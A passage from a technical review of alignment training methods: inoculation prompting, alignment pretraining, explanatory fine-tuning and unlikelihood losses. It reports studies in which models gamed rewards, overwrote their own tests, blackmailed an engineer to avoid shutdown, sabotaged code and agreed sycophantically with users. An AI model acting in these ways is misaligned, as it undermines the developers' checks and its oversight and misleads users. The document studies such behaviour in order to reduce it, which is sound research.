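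Taken at face value, the row with $w=0$ counts against loss masking. The model received every harmful document as input and was trained to write every comment, yet it lost most of the benefit on the constitution test. Perhaps learning to predict a document helps a model understand it well enough for the comment to teach something general. The late-comment model is compatible with this, since it also trained only on the comments in its final stage but had already learned to predict the documents.

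There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the small models did poorly on the constitution test. The standard method scored 37% and the model without comments 26%, while guessing gives 25%, so a score close to the no-comments model's is close to guessing. Second, most of the "harmful" documents were not very harmful. A stronger model re-scored 975 documents that had the highest harm score, gave the same score to only 2.7% of them and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets and source code. Setting $w=0$ therefore removed a lot of ordinary text from the loss, so the result is weak evidence about masking a few lines of insecure code.

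Replacing comments with reasons for refusing improved the model's choices in the dilemmas but made it worse at following the constitution and, surprisingly, at resisting jailbreaks. Commenting on harmful documents alone was worse than commenting on both harmful and harmless ones. A model that sees the assistant comment only on harmful text gets no examples of when an objection is unnecessary. This could matter for a coding dataset too, where it would be easy to explain every insecure query and none of the safe ones.

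The comments did not protect refusals from later training. After fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, with no clear advantage for early comments. This conflicts with the results of Maini and colleagues, whose modified pretraining data made refusals hold up better after math training. The two experiments used different fine-tuning data, and only Maini and colleagues put refusals into pretraining, so either difference could explain the conflict. Minder and colleagues also tested an easier solution, mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, which brought the rate back to about 2% for every model.

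### Whether describing a fault teaches it

A prohibition has to mention what it prohibits, and text about a fault could make the fault more likely even without an example of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025). *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They further trained pretrained Anthropic models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. One set described Anthropic's assistant Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never does it.

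In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents that said Claude had this fault, and fell to 3.5% after the documents that denied it. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the difference comes from what the documents claimed rather than from merely mentioning the fault.

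The increase could extend to acts that are hard to excuse as poor judgment. After brief further training that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on text describing Claude as reward hacking tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09% of coding tasks, up from 0.02%. More realistic chat training removed this increase and nearly all of the increase in deception, though milder forms of reward hacking sometimes remained slightly elevated. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on one subject than a normal dataset would contain (92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other, repeated three times).

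Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the same question from the beginning of pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. In two of the versions, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one version and badly in the other. The test offered one aligned and one misaligned action in each of 4,174 scenarios. The researchers had written documents for some of the scenarios and held out the rest:

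| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% in the held-out column is stronger evidence than the headline drop from 45% to 9%. Each scenario in the other column had roughly 2,800 documents about similar situations, which is close to training on the test. The held-out scenarios had no such documents, so their drop is harder to explain that way, although a single model wrote all the questions in a similar style.

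The documents about misaligned AI had much less effect, raising misaligned choices by 6 points where the model had read thousands of closely related documents and not at all elsewhere. After chat training, that model even made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to a bad behavior can make that behavior easier for later training to target. Adding such documents is still not a safe method, because they also found that doing so late in training could produce an increase in misaligned choices that survived chat training.

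Many of the documents about aligned AI also described the bad option, since they explained why the AI had turned it down. Together with the results of Hu and colleagues, this suggests that a description is risky mainly when it presents the fault as something the assistant does. "Assistants often paste user input into queries" is therefore a worse training sentence than "the assistant passes user input as a parameter", even if the first appears in an article that criticizes the practice. Both experiments tested attitudes and broad tendencies, not whether a detailed description teaches a model a technique it did not know, which is the bigger concern with an obscure exploit.

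The benefit of the aligned documents lasted through chat training. With a prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Late training worked nearly as well. Tice and colleagues trained a finished pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. After chat training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Minder and colleagues found a much larger advantage for starting early, but their dilemmas were less similar to the training data.

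These gains came with a drop of 2 to 4 points in average scores on seven ability tests. The documents also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

### Giving reasons as well as good examples

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, offer the most direct evidence on explanations. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from acting unethically in tests where doing so would serve its goal, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They generated about 10,000 similar situations and fine-tuned the model only on answers in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%.

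They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every answer, but it discussed the ethical problem more often. The best version of these instructions reduced the misaligned rate to about 3%. The result was similar when every dataset had the same number of transcripts, so having more examples does not explain it.

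In an even smaller dataset, the user, rather than the assistant, was in the difficult position and asked for advice on an ethical problem. The assistant gave a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations brought the rate to about 1%, as low as training on 85 million tokens of situations that resembled the test. The quality of the answers was critical. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude compared each answer with the constitution and rewrote it, the rate was 19%.

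They also trained on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. This training reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents resembled ordinary pretraining text and did not target the test. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form. This fits the idea that models mostly learn facts from documents and learn how to use those facts from chat.

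All of this is good evidence for including reasons in examples, but none of it compares a bare rule with an explained one. Kutasov and colleagues compared good behavior with and without discussion of ethics, and the answers with discussion may have been better in other ways. Their experiment doesn't measure how much an explanation adds to the sentence "always pass user values as parameters".

Training on near copies of a test lowered the misbehavior score on that test without improving behavior in a broader automated assessment, so it can hide a problem instead of solving it. This suggests testing on situations that look nothing like the training data. New situations also still expose failures in the industry's models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents.

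A model can also learn the wrong thing from the reason given for a rule. Some of the documents in which Claude never reward hacks gave the reason that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues tested, those documents reduced reward hacking but increased reasoning about how to get reward, from 0.5% to 2.2% of answers. A coding rule justified by "the security scanner will reject this" might teach the model to think about the scanner. An explanation of how the database interprets the input would avoid that, and it would still apply when no scanner is running.

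## Asking for the bad behavior in the training prompt

Rewriting bad text requires finding it and paying for a replacement. *Inoculation prompting* leaves the flawed answers alone and changes the request above them, so that it openly asks for the flaw. Two teams developed the method independently and published it in October 2025, in papers that share a title: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. For the coding assistant, the steps would be:

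1. Keep the training examples, including the answers with insecure queries.
2. Add an instruction to the requests, such as "Write code with a security flaw."
3. Fine-tune with the ordinary next-token loss on the answers.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model goes into use.

The loss still raises the probability of every insecure token. Asking for insecure code in the training prompt is meant to make that increase smaller and limit it mostly to a context that users will never create.

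### Why a request might do less harm than a prohibition

Because a training step pushes a token's logit up by one minus its current probability, a prompt that makes the insecure token likelier makes the step smaller. The 67% below comes from the earlier database example, and the other two probabilities are invented:

| Training prompt | Probability of `'%s'` before the step | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
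| Asks for insecure code | 95% | +0.05 |
| Says nothing about security | 67% | +0.33 |
| Forbids insecure code | 10% | +0.90 |

The last row gives a reason to worry about written prohibitions. If a model normally obeys "never paste user input into a query", it assigns a low probability to an insecure answer after that instruction, so training on one causes a large update. That update also makes insecure code more likely in the context where the developer forbade it, which could teach the model to ignore such instructions.

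### Separating two habits that always occur together

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with correct answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model kept both habits in conversations on other subjects. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish in those conversations but still often wrote in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model still often used Spanish but almost never wrote in capitals. The prompts separated the two habits even though every training answer had both.

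The separation was sometimes incomplete. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its tendency to write in capitals. In a repeat with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the model inoculated against Spanish wrote capitalized English in 75% of its answers when the test prompt ended with "Be concise", and in 35% when it didn't.

The same paper tested the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But the models kept the narrow behavior they were trained on, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote it without the prompt.

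To test whether the meaning of the prompt mattered, Tan and colleagues compared two prompts with similar wording. One described a model whose code often has a subtle error. The other, a placebo, described a model that writes code and notices that users often ask for it. Only the prompt that mentioned errors prevented emergent misalignment. Small differences in wording also mattered. "You are malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, but "You are evil" had much less effect.

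Another test used a prompt with no obvious connection to the habit. The researchers first trained Qwen to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice." This sentence then worked as an inoculation prompt when they trained the model on German answers, but not on a model that had skipped the first stage. A version with capital letters worked less well. Still, these results suggest that a prompt inoculates because it leads the model to expect the behavior.

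### Four kinds of flawed data

Wichers and colleagues tested in four settings whether a model can learn a skill from flawed answers without learning the flaw, a question closer to a developer's needs. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the flaw before training and how well it worked as an inoculation prompt.

| Flaw in the training answers | Model | Example of an inoculation prompt | Correlation |
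|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B base | Write code that works only on the given test | 0.57, measured in Mixtral |
| Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the user's math answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | Behave as if the above solution is correct | 0.57 |
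| Toxic but persuasive Reddit replies | Qwen 2 7B base | Write a very mean and disrespectful response | 0.69 |

In the coding setting, every training answer returned a hard-coded value instead of solving the problem, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model did better than the untrained one. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow the request from these answers. Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much worse, as did naming the wrong category (food or shoe size) instead of ambiance in the restaurant setting.

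Each prompt affected roughly the behavior it described. Asking for praise in the math setting produced a model that praised users less but agreed with their wrong answers as often as before. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" did reduce agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. A model that agrees less may still not give the correct answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a rebuilt version of this test, inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim.

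The correlations suggest a quick way to choose a prompt, which is to try several on the model before training and keep the one that brings out the flaw most often. This method is more useful for rejecting bad prompts than for ranking good ones. The correlations include neutral and unrelated prompts, so they partly reflect the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant instructions. In the math setting, all the prompts that did not increase agreement failed, but three that increased it a lot also worked poorly.

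Inoculation made two of the six models tested more willing to produce the flaw when asked. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. Preliminary results in the coding and Reddit settings suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Adding the prompts to clean data did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, so a developer may not need to identify every flawed answer before adding them.

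### The "less surprising" explanation

Both papers explain the effect in terms of how much is left to learn. Wichers and colleagues turn this into a simple formula, written here with shorter symbols:

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(D - T_s)$$

$T_0$ is how often the untrained model shows the flaw in ordinary use, and $T_s$ is how often it does so with the training prompt. $D$ is the rate that training on the data would eventually reach. $D - T_s$ is the change that training has to make, and $k$ is the share of that change that carries over to ordinary use.

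Suppose the flaw appears in 5% of ordinary answers and in every training answer, and $k$ is 0.9. If asking for the flaw already produces it 80% of the time, the formula predicts a final rate of 5 + 0.9 × 20, or 23%. Without an added prompt, training and use have the same context, so the rate would reach 100%.

A prompt can also ask for more of the bad behavior than the training data contain. The formula predicts that training will then reduce the flaw. In a discussion of the *Inoculation prompting* post, a member of the project came to favor this version of the explanation. In this version, if the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training answers, training on those answers should not strengthen the model's bad persona.

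Wichers and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-4.1 mini with pairs of traits. When they inoculated against brevity, the model still learned most of the playfulness in the training answers. But inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because a request for playful answers brings out some empathy too. A developer should measure what else a prompt brings out. For example, a prompt asking for "quick, careless code" might reduce insecure queries but also prevent the model from learning to write concisely.

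The formula does not explain the main coding result. None of the prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 model hard-code its answers, so $T_s$ was no higher than without a prompt, but the prompts still worked. Something else must have limited how much of the hard-coding carried over to ordinary use.

### Has the model only learned when to misbehave?

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point to a simpler possibility, which they call *conditionalization*. If every training example starts with the same sentence, the model can learn to show the behavior in the examples only after that sentence. This effect does not depend on what the sentence means, and it can suppress good behavior as well as bad when the sentence is absent. It corresponds to a low $k$ in the formula.

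Researchers repeated seven setups from the two papers and added irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about honey or Venus. These prompts suppressed some of the trained traits in five setups but not in the Spanish and capitals setup. Results from the coding setup were inconclusive. The real inoculation prompts often suppressed the desired trait too.

Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings of it, so that the model could not rely on one sentence. The varied wording usually restored the desired trait, but often brought back the undesired one. With insecure code, it removed the protection against emergent misalignment entirely. This doesn't prove that the original protection was only conditionalization, because varied wording might also make it harder for the model to connect the flaw with the request.

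Their objection explains only part of the effect. The placebo prompt in the experiment by Tan and colleagues was just as fixed as the one that worked. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that in models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that prompts requesting the trait did better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which would be strange if the model had only learned to misbehave after that prompt. Riché and Warncke themselves conclude that when the method works well, most of the effect is genuine inoculation.

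The amount of training may explain some of the disagreement. Wichers and colleagues trained on only about 1,700 examples in their trait-pair experiment and found little sign of conditionalization, with $k$ close to 1. Riché and Warncke used around 10,000 examples with a different model and found that irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more as the dataset grew. They also suggest that the two effects could work together, with a relevant prompt helping the model quickly learn to connect the flaw with the request, which leaves less pressure to learn the flaw in general. That could explain why inoculation worked on the Qwen 2 model even though it did not follow the instruction at first.

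A developer can check for conditionalization by training a second model with an irrelevant prompt in place of the inoculation prompt. If the flaw disappears from ordinary use in both models, the meaning of the inoculation prompt probably had little effect. Conditionalization matters because a flaw tied to a context can return when a user's prompt resembles that context.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that a prompt's wording is an unreliable guide to this resemblance. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models against emergent misalignment on five datasets of bad advice, then tested many prompts. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original inoculation prompt.

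For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations just before it started to answer and compared them with the average from training. The similarity between the two had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, while text similarity had a correlation of 0.67. For a habit of writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model family, but it suggests that searching for risky prompts by wording alone will miss some.

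### Testing prohibitions above flawed answers

There is little direct evidence that placing a prohibition above a flawed answer makes training worse. *How Hard Is It to Inoculate Against Misalignment Generalization?* (Jose, 2026) describes an Anthropic reinforcement learning experiment in which presenting bad actions as more misaligned increased wider misalignment. Jose could not reproduce this with supervised fine-tuning.

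The formula above offers one possible reason. If a flaw appears in 5% of ordinary answers, a prohibition can lower $T_s$ by at most 5 points. If the prohibition lowers the rate to 1%, the predicted final rate is about 94%, close to the 100% expected without a prompt. So the prohibition may not help, but it may not do much additional damage either. The formula predicts only how often the flaw appears, though, and a model could still become worse at obeying prohibitions.

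Models can also respond to the subject of a prompt more than to its meaning. Training a model on number lists written by another model that was told to love owls normally passes on some of that preference. When Tan and colleagues did this, a training prompt saying "You hate owls" prevented the transfer, but one about loving birds did not. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, after training, a negated version of the inoculation prompt often still brought out the misaligned behavior.

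A prohibition is safer when the answer that follows it obeys it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the request for the flaw only to examples that contain the flaw. It gives the clean examples a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negated versions of the request. This trains the model to obey prohibitions and makes the request less useful as a general signal for everything in the training data. The method requires the developer to know which examples are clean.

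Reinforcement learning creates a different problem, because the model writes its own training answers. If the prompt asks for a flaw, the model may produce more flawed answers and receive rewards for them. *Recontextualization*, which Azarbal and colleagues developed in 2025, uses one prompt to generate answers and another to train on them. For example, the model can answer a prompt that discourages the flaw, then train on that answer as if the prompt had permitted it. Tan and colleagues cite this as an effective way to reduce *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose. They also cite a related experiment in which removing explanatory context before training increased reward hacking. So a mismatch between the two prompts can help or hurt, depending on its direction.

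Results for ordinary inoculation in reinforcement learning are mixed. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, found no clear benefit in open models. Their "please hack" prompt had the highest average misalignment, but the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much from this.

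Mallen noted in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts seem to work better in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, plausibly because in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers after reading the prompt, so they already fit it. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers already exist and may contain a flaw that a general prompt would never bring out. Jose found that simple prompts that work in toy setups do not scale to more complex setups, so a developer with a fixed dataset should describe the actual flaw ("paste the user's input into the query") instead of asking for bad code in general.

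### Replacing the request with removable weights

A prompt can't bring out behavior that the model refuses to show or hasn't learned. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior while attached. They train this adapter on examples of the undesired trait alone, then freeze it and train a second adapter on the real data, which contain both desired and undesired traits. Before deployment, they discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second. *Preventative steering* applies the same idea to the model's activations.

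In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model did not know. With the inoculation adapter, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. The adapter also suppressed hate speech in a model that could not be inoculated with a prompt because it refused to produce hate speech on request.

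Across nine setups, the basic version strongly suppressed undesired traits but lost more of the desired trait than inoculation prompting did. Two versions that adjust the adapter's influence preserved more of the desired trait but suppressed undesired traits less. The confidence intervals were wide, so the overall advantage over older methods is uncertain.

The clearest benefit was that fewer unexpected prompts brought the flaw back. After inoculation prompting, even the prompt "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could cause misalignment. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers of this kind for the basic adapter in three setups, but found some for the adjustable versions. Discarding the adapter removes the context that the model could have tied the flaw to. The suppression depends on the trait that the adapter carries. When the researchers attached an adapter with random weights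 instead, the model learned the undesired trait about as strongly as in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Teaching the excuse in advance

If a prompt can make a flaw acceptable during training, training on documents beforehand might do the same. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model could score well only by cheating.

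The documents seemed to work at first, since the model defended reward hacking in conversation, held to this view when challenged, and judged its own hacks more favorably. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, while the five without scored 0.25 to 0.36. Inoculation prompts in the same environment kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to hack.

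The documents also explained how reward hacking works, and the model learned to hack sooner. This probably doesn't account for the extra misalignment, since both groups were hacking almost all the time by the end. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents didn't break an association between hacking and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining, and may have strengthened it. Documents that created a new association, between reward hacking and *consequentialist* ethics (which judges acts by their results), had the intended effect. With these documents, learning to hack made the model reason that way more often.

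The experiment used one model and one training environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to rely on a model's statements about a prohibited behavior. A coding assistant could correctly repeat the intended explanation for an insecure example in its training data and still learn the wrong lesson from the next insecure example.

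## Penalizing chosen tokens with an unlikelihood loss

An inoculation prompt still trains the model to write the insecure query, while an unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of the tokens that make it insecure. The result therefore does not depend on how the model interprets a warning or an instruction. However, many of the method's problems arise because penalizing one token does not determine which token replaces it.

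### How one penalty changes the probabilities

Welleck and colleagues introduced the loss in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position $t$, the developer chooses a set $C_t$ of tokens to penalize:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Each term is zero when the model gives token $c$ no probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches one. The *token-level* version adds this loss, weighted by $\alpha$, to the next-token loss on existing text. In the *sequence-level* version, the model writes its own continuation, and the loss penalizes the bad tokens in it. This takes more compute because the model has to generate text during training, but it targets mistakes the model actually makes.

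For a single penalized token, the effect on the logits follows from the chain rule. The loss changes with $p_c$ at a rate of $1/(1-p_c)$. Under the softmax, $p_c$ changes at a rate of $p_c(1-p_c)$ with its own logit and $-p_c p_j$ with the logit of another token $j$. Multiplying these rates, and reversing the sign because training moves downhill, gives the changes from a step of size 1:

$$\Delta a_c = -p_c \qquad\qquad \Delta a_j = p_j\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

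The loss raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, whether the token is good or bad. Suppose the database query can continue with `'%s'`, `'{}'` (which pastes in the user's input through a different Python function), or the safe `?`.

| Next token | Before | Logit change from penalizing `'%s'` | After the penalty | After an ordinary step on `?` | After both at once |
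|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `'%s'` (insecure) | 60% | −0.60 | 36% | 41% | 22% |
| `'{}'` (insecure) | 30% | +0.45 | 51% | 28% | 43% |
| `?` (safe) | 10% | +0.15 | 13% | 31% | 35% |

The penalty reduces the probability of `'%s'` more than a single ordinary step on the safe token does, but it makes the other insecure token the most likely one. The total share of insecure continuations falls only from 90% to 87% with the penalty, compared with 69% after the ordinary step and 65% with both. So a developer who counts only `'%s'` would greatly overestimate the penalty's benefit.

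Adding `'{}'` to the penalized set doesn't solve this. Each token's penalty raises the other token's logit, and in this example the net change to the logit of `'{}'` is +0.15. Its probability rises from 30% to 39% even though the loss penalizes it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues identified this problem in the general formula in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022). One solution is to penalize the combined probability of the bad tokens, $-\log(1 - \sum_c p_c)$, which lowers all their logits. Jiang and colleagues instead compare each bad token with the correct one, which leaves the logits of unrelated tokens unchanged.

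### Penalties that fade and penalties that keep pushing

*Gradient ascent* is a simpler way to reverse training. It flips the sign of the next-token loss, so that training makes the bad text less likely. Researchers have used it mainly for *unlearning*, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a gentler alternative known as NPO. For a bad answer $y$ to a request $x$, with $p$ short for $p(y \mid x)$, the three losses are:

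$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log p \qquad L_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1-p) \qquad L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

(The unlikelihood formula is for a one-token answer. For longer answers, the loss adds up a term for each penalized token.) The reference probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model made before training. NPO's gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

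$$W = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly this happens. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. The table gives the downward push on the logit of a one-token answer that started at 60%:

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO, $\beta = 1$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
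|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.79 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on a bad token when its probability is already close to zero, which also distorts the rest of the distribution. If three tokens have probabilities of 66%, 33% and 1%, one step of gradient ascent to penalize the third raises the first to 73% and lowers the second to 26%. An unlikelihood step barely changes any of them. Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* uses the term *squeezing effect* for gradient ascent's tendency to move probability toward the most likely alternative, which is stronger when the penalized output was already unlikely. Preference optimization has a related problem, likelihood displacement, in which even the preferred answer can lose probability.

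Gradient ascent tends to destroy the model if training continues. Zhang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 and then tried to make it forget some of them. For forgetting 1% of the data, gradient ascent worked best at the sixth step, then rapidly got worse. Adding a *retain loss*, the ordinary next-token loss on data the model should keep, did not prevent this. The best stopping point varied from run to run without a clear pattern.

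NPO was much more stable. With a retain loss, it was the only method that achieved meaningful forgetting of 10% of the data while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test comparing the model with one retrained without the forgotten authors gave a p-value above 0.05. That is a fairly weak standard, since a test can miss a real difference.

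### Repetition, dialogue, grammar and negation

Repetition is easy to penalize because a program can find every repeated phrase. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely token. To apply the sequence-level penalty, they fine-tuned the model for only 1,500 steps, using the original loss for about half of them. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

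| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | |

Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons. Fine-tuning the larger GPT-2 with the sequence-level penalty lowered its repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it only to 46.0%. However, perplexity was worse with the penalty, at 18.5 compared with 15.8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

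Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the loss to contradictions, which depend on meaning, in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They trained a chatbot normally on consistent pairs of sentences and penalized every token of the second sentence in contradictory pairs. Before this training, the model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one in 18% of test cases. Afterward it did so in 78%, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

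The model also learned when a reply was contradictory, rather than avoiding certain sentences altogether. The reply "I love running" became much less likely after a speaker said they did not like running, but more likely after the speaker said they did. This is encouraging for the database example, where context also matters because `'%s'` is harmless in a log message. The test compared probabilities of fixed replies drawn from the same kind of data as the training pairs, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot would contradict itself in conversation.

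Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, compared unlikelihood with another kind of penalty. They trained a small recurrent network on Wikipedia and used wrong verb forms as negative examples, such as "are" in "An industrial park with several companies are located". Their *token-level margin loss* requires the correct word to beat the wrong one by a fixed amount:

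$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - (\log p_{\text{good}} - \log p_{\text{bad}})\big)$$

The difference between the two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The loss therefore raises the good token's logit by 1 and lowers the bad token's by 1 until the gap reaches $\delta$, and does not directly affect any other token. A sentence-level version compares whole sentences in the same way. These averages cover the ten agreement tests in the study:

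| Loss added to the next-token loss | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 49.5 |
| Unlikelihood | 92.7% | 50.3 |
| Sentence-level margin | 96.6% | 56.4 |
| Token-level margin | 97.8% | 50.4 |

Unlikelihood needed a weight of 1,000 to work. This was the largest weight the researchers tried, so a larger one might have done better. A likely reason it needed so much weight is that its gradient is proportional to the wrong verb's probability, which is often low because many other words could come next. The margin loss keeps pushing the wrong verb down as long as its score is too close to the right verb's.

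The margin loss also helped beyond the words it penalized. When Noji and Takamura removed the negative examples for every verb in the test, or for a whole type of sentence, accuracy mostly held up. A developer may therefore not need to list every form of an insecure query, although the experiment tested only grammar in a small model.

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, used an unlikelihood loss to teach a model what "not" means. BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, completed both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by" with "Apple". The researchers showed BERT a true sentence followed by its negation and penalized the word that made the negation false. Across four sets of negated statements, the model's top answer was the forbidden word 4% of the time on average, down from 9%. Most of the drop came from the penalty, since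 the rate fell only to 8% in a control without it. Accuracy on the original statements stayed about the same.

Without the true sentence, the method performed poorly on both negated and ordinary statements, presumably because the model had no information about why the word was wrong. Little of the advantage on negation remained after further training on two large datasets. BERT is far weaker than current models, but its errors illustrate a risk of written prohibitions, which is that a model can predict much the same continuation with the word "not" as without it.

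In *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried to stop translation models from answering in the wrong language. They used each correct translation as a good example with the tag naming its target language, and as a bad example, to be penalized, with a random language tag instead. This reduced wrong-language output by 48.0% on average and required almost no extra training. Korbak and colleagues also tried unlikelihood during pretraining, a harder setting that the next section covers.

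### Does the behavior disappear or only become less likely?

A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, concludes that gradient ascent and NPO may redistribute probability without removing what the model knows. Most recent evidence supports this conclusion, but that evidence comes mainly from tests of factual knowledge.

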